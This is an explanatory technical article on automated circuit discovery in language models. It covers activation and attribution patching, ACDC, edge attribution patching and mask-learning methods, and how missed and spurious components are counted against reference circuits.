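# Missed and Spurious Components in Automated Circuit Discovery

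## Circuits, patching and the two kinds of error

Automated circuit discovery methods find which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute. The network is usually a language model and the behaviour is usually narrow, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. A program scores the network's parts by their effect on the behaviour and keeps those that score above a *threshold*. The parts it keeps form a *circuit*. The circuit is wrong if it leaves out a part that helps to produce the behaviour (a *missed component*) or includes a part that plays no role in it (a *spurious component*).

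Researchers first found circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on one model and one behaviour at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the most laborious step, pruning unneeded connections.

### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into *logits*, one raw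 score for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Since units add to the stream, the input to any unit is the sum of the original token embeddings and the outputs of all earlier units. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a *computational graph* whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge as running from one node to another if the output of the first is a direct input to the second. A head in layer 2 thus has an edge to a head in layer 9, whatever the layers between them do. Conmy and colleagues work with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A finer graph can treat every neuron as a node, or give each token position its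 own copy of every node. A *component* is a node or an edge, and a circuit is a subgraph made of some of these components.

### Two test behaviours

Two behaviours of GPT-2 small recur throughout the literature. The first is indirect object identification, or IOI. When a sentence opens with "John and Mary went to the store" and goes on with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the model should complete it with "John", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured this with the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.)

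They found a circuit of 26 heads by hand. At the second "Mary", some of these heads detect that the name is a repeat. Others carry that information to the last token, where it steers a group called Name Mover Heads away from "Mary". The Name Movers then copy the remaining name into the output. The circuit also has Backup Name Mover Heads, which do this copying only when the ordinary Name Movers are disabled.

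The other behaviour is Greater-Than. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model should put its probability on two-digit endings above 17. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) scores the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. GPT-2 small reached 81.7% on 10,000 such sentences, on a scale from −100% to 100%. In the paper's hand-made circuit, a few attention heads pick out the start year and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years.

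### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

In *activation patching*, researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) and seeing how this affects the model's answer. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens software library, works through an example on IOI. Both prompts open with "After John and Mary went to the store". The clean prompt continues with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the corrupted prompt has "John" in place of the second "Mary".

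1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation. The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" comes to 4.276.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The same difference is now −2.738, because "Mary" has become the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.
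4. Take the logit difference once more and express it as a share of the gap between the two runs: (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

The gap here is 7.014. A patch that moved the logit difference from −2.738 to 0.769 would close half of the gap and score 0.5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for each component of interest.

When the tutorial patches the residual stream position by position, the score is high only at the second name until about layer 7, and then only at the last token. Heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information from the second name to the last token. A companion notebook, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, patches the 144 heads one at a time on eight such prompts. About ten stand out, and most of them belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with far more work. The sweep did not find the Backup Name Movers.

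Patching picks out components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so its scores depend on the pair chosen. In this pair, the only difference is which name comes second. Heads that detect that the sentence needs a name behave the same in both runs, so patching cannot show them. To catch more of the circuit, Wang and colleagues used corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01", so that a component given the corrupted value favours nearly every year, including the wrong ones.

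Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over the alternatives, but they warn that a patch that only damages the model can look like a success. In the example above, a patch that made the two names equally likely would bring the logit difference to zero and score 0.39 without restoring anything.

### Noising, denoising and ablation

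The procedure above puts clean values into a corrupted run, which is called *denoising*. It tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. *Noising* goes the other way. It puts a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Kramár and colleagues define a component's effect by noising:

effect = L(clean run with the component's corrupted value) − L(clean run)

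Here L is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference. They average the effect over many prompt pairs and rank components by its absolute size.

The two directions of patching often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which components A and B both feed a third, C, and only C feeds the output.

| Toy circuit | Noising one component at a time finds | Denoising one component at a time finds |
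|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B and C | C only |
| C needs either A or B | C only | A, B and C |

If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still intact. In real transformers, a late head that depends on an earlier one resembles the first case, and redundant heads such as the Backup Name Movers resemble the second. ACDC and the method of Kramár and colleagues both use noising, so redundancy is a persistent cause of missed components in both.

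A researcher can also remove a component's contribution, which is called *ablation*, and must choose what to put in its place. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later units depend on the average activation as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies between the prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice. *Resample ablation* inserts the component's value on another prompt, and for a single component it is the same as noising.

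Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and averages push the model into states it never reaches on real text. But in their own tests on two tiny transformers compiled from a known program, ACDC did poorly with resampled values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise found that changing the measure or the corruption method can change what an experiment appears to show. Researchers face the same choice when they ablate everything outside a finished circuit to test its *faithfulness*, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output.

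### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs one forward pass (one complete run of the model) for each component it tests, and the number of components rises steeply with the size of the model and how finely the graph divides it.

| Components tested | Forward passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLPs | 156 |
| GPT-2 small, edges | about 32,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, each head at each of 100 tokens | 120,000 |
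| Chinchilla 70B, each neuron at each of 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion |

*Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measure L changes as each activation changes. In the noising direction the formula is:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of L with respect to the activation, taken on the clean run)

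The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose a head's output had only two entries (in GPT-2 small it has 768), with values 1.0 and −0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.2 and 0.3 on the corrupted one. The entries then change by −0.8 and 0.8. If the gradient of the logit difference is 2.0 for the first entry and 0.5 for the second, the estimate is (−0.8 × 2.0) + (0.8 × 0.5) = −1.2, so noising this head should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

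Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes, however many components there are. For the GPT-2 XL case in the table, Nanda estimates that this reduces compute by a factor of 30,000. Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the method to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They estimate an edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sending node's output by the gradient at the receiving node's input.

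The formula assumes that L changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. When it doesn't, the estimate is wrong, sometimes badly. In Nanda's trial on IOI, the estimates were close to the results of actual patching for the outputs of individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates only to rank components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones, a step they call *verification*.

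### Counting the errors

Once a method has returned a circuit, one can grade it against a *reference circuit*, the one taken as correct. Each component of the network then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives, which are in both circuits;
- false positives, which are only in the discovered circuit (spurious components);
- false negatives, which are only in the reference circuit (missed components);
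- true negatives, which are in neither.

*Recall* is the share of true components that the method found, TP / (TP + FN). *Precision* is the share of found components that are true, TP / (TP + FP). The *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant components that the method included, FP / (FP + TN).

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for 16 small transformers from InterpBench, a benchmark whose networks have circuits known in advance. In one network with eight true edges, EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, found two, missed six and added five spurious ones, for a recall of 25% (2/8) and a precision of 29% (2/7). Over all 16 networks, its average recall was 49% and its average precision 85%. Missed edges made up between 72% and 81% of all errors for the three methods whose errors they broke down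 by type. These percentages are coarse because nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges, and missing one of them halves the recall.

In a large graph, a circuit can have a low false-positive rate and still consist mostly of spurious edges. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68. Its precision was therefore 100%, though that doesn't show how many true edges it missed. If it had also kept 1% of the remaining edges, the circuit would have gained about 320 spurious ones and its precision would have fallen below 18%.

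### What each error costs

People increasingly want circuits for practical work as well as for explanation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning among the uses. If an engineer disables a circuit to remove a behaviour, but the circuit lacks a backup component, the backup takes over and some of the behaviour survives. In a safety audit, a missed component is a route to the behaviour that nobody has examined. An engineer who edits or fine-tunes spurious components alters parts of the model that may serve some other purpose, and a researcher who tries to explain them describes steps that the model does not perform. A high faithfulness score does not rule these errors out, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness sometimes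 favours the worse of two discovered circuits.

Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Nanda argues that for attribution patching, false negatives matter far more than false positives. Yin and colleagues hold that spurious edges are generally the greater problem in practice, though they do not test this. They probably disagree because they are considering different stages of the process. Nanda is describing a first pass, after which a researcher actually patches the leading candidates. This second step can rule out a spurious component with one more forward pass per prompt pair, but a missed component may never be checked. Yin and colleagues' method outputs a final circuit, so any spurious edge remains in it.

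## How discovery methods set the threshold

Circuit discovery methods fall into three families, and each applies the threshold at a different stage. Greedy search removes edges one at a time and compares the damage from each removal with the threshold. Ranking methods score every edge first and then cut the list at the threshold. Mask learning trains a switch for each component, under a penalty that turns most of the switches off.

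### Greedy search

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and prunes it. It measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here the two distributions are the next-token predictions of the full model and of the pruned graph, in which every removed edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The user chooses the graph, the prompt pairs and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

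1. Set the current circuit H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next node and go through the edges that enter it.
4. Remove one of these edges provisionally, which gives H_new, and run the model.
5. If KL(G‖H_new) − KL(G‖H) < τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. When no nodes are left, return H.

ACDC deletes more edges when τ is high, so a high τ is the strict setting. Step 5 compares the new graph with the current circuit, so τ limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence but not the total increase. If τ is 0.05 and 100 deletions each raise the divergence by 0.04, ACDC accepts all of them and ends at a divergence of 4. By comparison, the manual IOI circuit has a divergence of 0.44 from the full model.

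Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a small four-layer transformer that has to name the next function argument in a Python docstring. The table shows two of their runs beside the manual circuit for this task.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Manual circuit | 37 | 1.1 |

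The strict run nearly matches the manual circuit in size but misses a supporting head that the loose run finds. The same trade-off occurs in IOI. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit, so it missed 17 heads and added no spurious ones. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from the Negative Name Movers, which are heads that lower the correct answer's logit, but it also included several heads that are not in the manual circuit.

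The result also depends on the order in which ACDC visits edges, because each deletion changes the graph in which it tests the next edge. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher- to lower-numbered heads. On the induction task, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen in the text, they got better results with the heads in ascending order. In a toy transformer with two redundant heads, either of which is enough to produce the output, ACDC deletes the first one it visits and then has to keep the second, so no positive τ recovers both.

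Later greedy methods address part of this problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a version that repeats its passes until it can delete nothing more, whereas ACDC tests each edge once. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes under eight random deletion orders and keeps the smallest circuit. Both changes help remove spurious components, but neither would restore the second of two redundant heads.

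### Ranking

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, first scores the edges with attribution-patching estimates, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The threshold is k or, equivalently, the smallest absolute score among the edges kept.

EAP's scores do not depend on k, so raising k only adds edges. Lowering τ in ACDC may also remove edges, because a different τ changes the early deletions and therefore the later tests. EAP is simpler, but it scores each edge with the rest of the network intact and ignores how removing one edge changes the importance of another.

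EAP also cannot use the KL divergence as its measure. On the clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task measures such as the logit difference.

The same trouble can affect single edges under any measure. An edge may have almost no gradient on the clean prompt and still change the output once its value is fully corrupted, and EAP then ranks it too low. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a variant called EAP-IG, after an older technique named integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

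score of edge u→v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σ (gradient of the loss at v's input on blend k), summed over k = 1 to m

Blend k lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean ones. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. The EAP-IG paper used m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP but is still far faster than patching each edge. The KL divergence also has non-zero gradients at the blends, so EAP-IG can use it as a metric.

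On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gain seems to come from the highest-ranked edges. EAP-IG's ranking matched the ranking from actual activation patching better than EAP's did among roughly the first 50 edges, but generally not further down. Most edges are irrelevant to the task, so errors near the bottom of the ranking matter little for a small circuit.

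The top k edges may not form a working circuit, because some may start from a node that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit or lead to a node whose output goes nowhere. Hanna and colleagues therefore built their EAP-IG circuits greedily, starting from the output. At each step, they considered only edges leading into a node already in the circuit and added the one with the highest absolute score. This ensures that every node has a path to the output. They then pruned nodes with no remaining input.

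The pruning can make k misleading. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits and cut its 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and much of the rest of the circuit depended on that edge. *MINAR* (2026) avoids such losses by building circuits from complete paths between input and output.

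### Mask learning

The third family lets gradient descent choose the components. In *subnetwork probing*, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, each unit gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1. The original method used the masks to set a model's weights to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted it so that a mask of 1 gives a node its clean activation, a mask of 0 gives it the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

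KL divergence from the full model + λ × (expected number of masks above zero).

The masks are random variables that range from −0.1 to 1.1 before the method clips them to between 0 and 1. Training can therefore adjust them smoothly and still bring many of them to exactly 0 or 1. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

The setting λ acts as a penalty on each component kept. Training tends to keep a component if losing it would raise the divergence by more than λ, so λ is a rough counterpart of τ, except that training adjusts all the masks together rather than in a fixed order. The size of the circuit that a given λ will produce is hard to predict. Conmy and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 250.

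*Edge Pruning*, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, puts masks on edges as well as nodes and lets the user set a target size. If s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and t the target, the penalty is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise the penalty, so the penalty keeps growing while the circuit is too large. In the GPT-2 runs, t rose from zero to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Because runs usually end slightly below the target, the researchers sometimes set the target above 1, a sparsity that no circuit can reach.

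Edge Pruning applies a second cut-off at the end, when it rounds the masks. It takes the average mask value as the share of masks to keep, then searches for the rounding point that keeps that share. This point is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants a circuit of an exact size can move it.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using 200 examples and circuits that left out 96.6% of the edges. Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. Edge Pruning also found a circuit of 1,464 edges in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The circuit scored 87.25% on a test of Boolean logic, compared with 89.25% for the full model. That run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

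### The ROC curve and the 2023 comparison

When two methods are compared at one threshold each, the difference in their results may reflect the thresholds more than the methods. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each method at many thresholds and plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve is a circuit, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical axis. A threshold that keeps no edges gives the bottom left corner, and one that keeps every edge gives the top right. A good method's curve rises steeply at the left because the method finds most true edges before it includes many spurious ones.

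The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the sweep in one number. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a random ordering. For a ranking method, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one.

The comparison covered ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance score for pruning (HISP), an older method that keeps the k heads with the highest gradient-based scores. In the adapted form used here, HISP is nearly the same as attribution patching on nodes. The five tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and two performed by tiny compiled transformers, computing the proportion of x's in a list (tracr-xproportion) and reversing a list (tracr-reverse). The table gives the AUCs for edges, with removed activations replaced by corrupted ones.

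| Task | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| tracr-xproportion | Task measure | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
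| tracr-reverse | Task measure | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks with the KL divergence, but with the task measures its score falls to 0.461 on Greater-Than and HISP scores higher on IOI. Averaged over all five tasks with the task measures, HISP scores 0.72, subnetwork probing 0.64 and ACDC 0.58. If the KL divergence replaces the task measures on the three language tasks, ACDC has the highest average at 0.72, followed by HISP at 0.71.

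The choice of ablation matters as much. Patching with zeros let ACDC recover both compiled transformers perfectly, but on IOI, with KL divergence as the metric, it lowered ACDC's AUC from 0.869 to 0.539. Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was not robust and that all the methods were very sensitive to such choices. In the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call the results relatively poor and credit the paper mainly with the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test the algorithms against known circuits.

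The test design has remained in use, although its original result has been superseded. Syed and colleagues used it to show that EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three language tasks. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, reported an average AUC of 97% for attention heads, using a method that calculates contributions algebraically instead of by patching. *IBCircuit* (2026) still compares methods by their ROC curves on IOI and Greater-Than.

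### Why a good ROC point can be a poor circuit

A ROC curve does not show how rare true edges are. The reference circuit for IOI contains only 1,041 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Suppose a method reaches 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is close to the top left corner of the plot. It finds 937 of the true edges but also includes 1,548 of the 30,959 irrelevant ones. The resulting circuit has 2,485 edges and a precision of 38%.

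The same point on the plot means something different for each task, because the share of true edges differs.

| Task | Edges in the graph | True edges | True edges found | Spurious edges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 32,000 | 1,041 | 937 | 1,548 | 38% |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| Greater-Than | 32,000 | 262 | 236 | 1,587 | 13% |

For 90% precision on IOI at the same recall, the method could include only 104 spurious edges, a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. All the useful thresholds therefore lie in a thin strip at the left edge of the plot. Any point with a false-positive rate above 2% represents a circuit with more than 600 spurious edges, yet that region makes up nearly all of the area under the curve. Two methods can therefore have the same AUC but differ greatly at the useful thresholds.

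A precision–recall curve shows the problem better because it plots precision directly. Hanna and colleagues used one to compare EAP with EAP-IG. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG had higher precision and recall, while on the edges of the IOI circuit the two were about equal. Both kinds of curve are reliable only if the reference circuit is accurate, and Conmy and colleagues warn that the manual circuits probably contain mistakes.

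### Better selection from the same scores

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that attribution and mask learning located circuits better than the alternatives. Most work on attribution has tried to improve the scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and changed the method for selecting edges from them.

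An edge with a positive score helps the model do the task, and one with a negative score hurts it. A method that keeps only the edges with the highest signed scores drops the negative ones, so the circuit may do the task better than the model does. Ranking by absolute score keeps negative edges, but it can keep so many that the circuit does worse than the model. One of the changes Nikankin and colleagues made was to set a minimum share of positive edges. With k = 100 and a ratio of 0.6, their rule first takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 edges with the largest absolute scores from the rest.

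They also recomputed the scores on ten resampled versions of the data to check whether the signs were stable. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges were positive in some samples and negative in others. A filter based on confidence intervals removes such edges before selection, but it does not control the overall rate of spurious components.

Their last change replaced greedy construction with *integer linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. If a(e) is the score of edge e, and x(e) is 1 when the circuit includes the edge and 0 when it doesn't, the program maximises

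Σ a(e)·x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k.

Further constraints require every node in the circuit, except the input and output, to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. This can beat a greedy search. For example, a graph might have two routes from input to output, one through node A and one through node B, while the circuit is allowed two edges.

| Route | Edge from the input | Edge to the output | Total |
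|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Through B | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A greedy search that works back from the output selects the edge from A, because 3 is more than 1, and then completes that route for a total of 5. The integer program evaluates both edges at once and selects the route through B.

In practice, the gains were modest. Nikankin and colleagues tested six model-task combinations using MIB's two scores, which average over many circuit sizes. On the score that measures closeness to the full model, integer programming with the ratio rule beat the greedy baseline in four cases and did worse in two. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average gap from perfect faithfulness fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Integer programming with the confidence filter also came out ahead in four of the six cases on the other score, which rewards task performance.

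The integer program found edge sets with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these sets were not much more faithful, so the scores are probably the weak point. The program also becomes slow on large graphs, and the best ratio differs between tasks, so each new task needs tuning.

### What each kind of threshold holds constant

A fixed size, such as k = 200, makes methods easy to compare because every circuit has the same number of edges. But the right number differs between tasks. Even with a perfect ranking, a 200-edge circuit can reach at most 19% recall on IOI and must contain at least 163 spurious edges on the docstring task, measured against the reference circuits in the table above.

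If the score is fixed instead, every edge has to meet the same threshold, and the circuit's size can vary with the task. But scores come in the units of the measure. Syed and colleagues drew their example circuits at cut-offs of 0.009 for Greater-Than, 0.077 for IOI and 0.244 for docstrings, a 27-fold range. Greater-Than uses differences in probability and the other two use differences in logits, so one cut-off cannot work for all three.

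Within a single task, a fixed score is more useful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses one τ, chosen on a control condition, for all five conditions, so that tuning could not explain any differences between the circuits. Moving to the next τ up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed transfer efficiency, the study's performance measure, by at most 5.5 percentage points. At least in that study, performance was a poor guide to how many edges belonged in the circuit.

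A faithfulness target sets the performance a circuit must reach and lets its size vary. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a target of 90% of full-model accuracy to test a form of training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. Over 96 runs, the trained models needed a median of 5.2 times fewer edges to reach that target. A faithfulness target is a natural choice for finding a circuit that works, but the method doesn't have to add backups or negative components once the circuit reaches the target.

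*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a binary search over the ranked edges for the smallest circuit that meets a faithfulness target. Each step halves the range of possible sizes. The search assumes that faithfulness rises steadily with circuit size, but adding a negative edge can lower faithfulness, and the search may then settle on a larger circuit than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the result of a similar search "quasi-minimal". That search guarantees that removing the next component in its order would make the circuit miss its target, but other components may still be unnecessary.

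Even among circuits of similar size and faithfulness, the edges included can depend on the random seed. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. Within a task, the circuits had almost the same sparsity and KL divergence. But for any two of them, usually only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

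## What a discovered circuit is compared with

Equally faithful circuits can contain different edges, so faithfulness doesn't show which edges are correct. Researchers therefore count missed and spurious components by comparing a discovered circuit with a reference circuit, which they treat as correct. Mistakes in the reference distort both counts. If a method finds an edge that the model uses but the reference lacks, that edge counts as spurious, and if it leaves out an edge that the reference wrongly includes, that edge counts as missed.

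Reference circuits come from manual analyses of real models, from programs compiled into transformers, and from networks trained to contain a known circuit.

### Circuits found by hand

The circuits found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings served as references in ACDC's ROC study and in many later studies. Conmy and colleagues expect these circuits to include extraneous edges and to lack some important ones, because the people who found them often reported limits to their understanding.

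In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit directly by overwriting one node of GPT-2 small at a time with its value on another prompt and counting how often the model's answer changed across 10,000 IOI prompts. Overwriting a node in the circuit changed the answer on 2.8% of prompts on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it, but some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside ones. The test is better at finding missed components than spurious ones, because a head with a small effect may still belong in the circuit if a backup head compensates for it.

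The largest gap was the first layer's MLP, which those averages exclude. Overwriting it changed the answer on 99.9% of prompts, but the reference omits it because Wang and colleagues did not study MLPs. They reasoned that IOI only requires moving information between tokens, which attention heads do, and treated the MLPs as part of the connections between heads, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. That choice is defensible, but it means this MLP counts as a spurious component when a method finds it.

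Researchers also convert the same published circuit into different numbers of edges, probably because they draw the network's graph in slightly different ways.

| Behaviour | Reference edges in Conmy and colleagues | Reference edges in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 |

A method that exactly recovered the 24-edge version of the docstring circuit would still miss at least 13 edges when compared with the 37-edge version. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports that when everything outside the 24-edge circuit is resampled, the circuit gives the model's own answer on only 34% of prompts. ACDC circuits of the same size averaged 36%, so when ACDC disagrees with this reference, it isn't obvious which is wrong.

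Manual circuits also come from different experimental procedures. Miller and colleagues compared what seven earlier studies ablated, what they replaced it with, and at which tokens, and found that no two studies used the same combination.

### Programs compiled into transformers

The algorithm in a compiled network is known in advance. A programmer writes it in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights. Researchers can then tell from the program which heads and MLPs the network uses, and for what.

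Two of these networks were in ACDC's ROC study, where ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all did badly with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between the reference, which listed the edges that matter under zero ablation, and the algorithms, which used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues replaced the reference with the edges that matter under resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

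Their one other change was to have subnetwork probing and HISP score edges instead of nodes. A node-based method has to include the edge between any two important nodes, even if that edge does nothing. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement came from the new reference. Conmy and colleagues had removed the same mismatch by switching ACDC to zeros instead of changing the reference, and got perfect recovery.

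An edge can be true under one ablation but not the other, as in the network that computes the proportion of x's. Given the tokens y, x, z, x, w, this network should output the proportion of x's so far at each position: 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. It has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, but uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head.

| Edge | What it carries | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resample ablation |
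|---|---|---|---|
| Input → first MLP | The tokens | Yes | Yes |
| First MLP → second head | A mark of 1 for each x and 0 for anything else | Yes | Yes |
| Input → second head | The positions of the tokens | Yes | No |
| Second head → output | The average of the marks | Yes | Yes |

At the fourth token, the head averages the marks 0, 1, 0 and 1 to get 0.5. It needs the positions in order to include the first four tokens and leave out the fifth.

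If we now ablate the edge from the input to the second head, using z, w, w, y, x as the corrupted prompt, the fourth token becomes y. The head uses only the positions from this edge, and those haven't changed, so it still outputs 0.5 and the edge looks irrelevant. Zero ablation deletes the positions. If the head then averaged over all five tokens, for example, it would output 0.4 everywhere, and the edge would look essential.

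Suppose a method returns only the other three edges. Its recall is 75% against the zero-ablation reference and 100% against the resample-ablation reference. Miller and colleagues argue that the right reference depends on whether the task includes working out the positions.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Compiled networks are a poor substitute for trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each program variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to represent many variables in the same dimensions. A discovery method could do well on compiled networks by relying on these peculiarities.

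Gupta and colleagues therefore built InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to implement a prescribed circuit. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The trained networks have more heads per layer than the compiled ones (up to four, rather than the usual one or two) so that some heads can stay outside the circuit.

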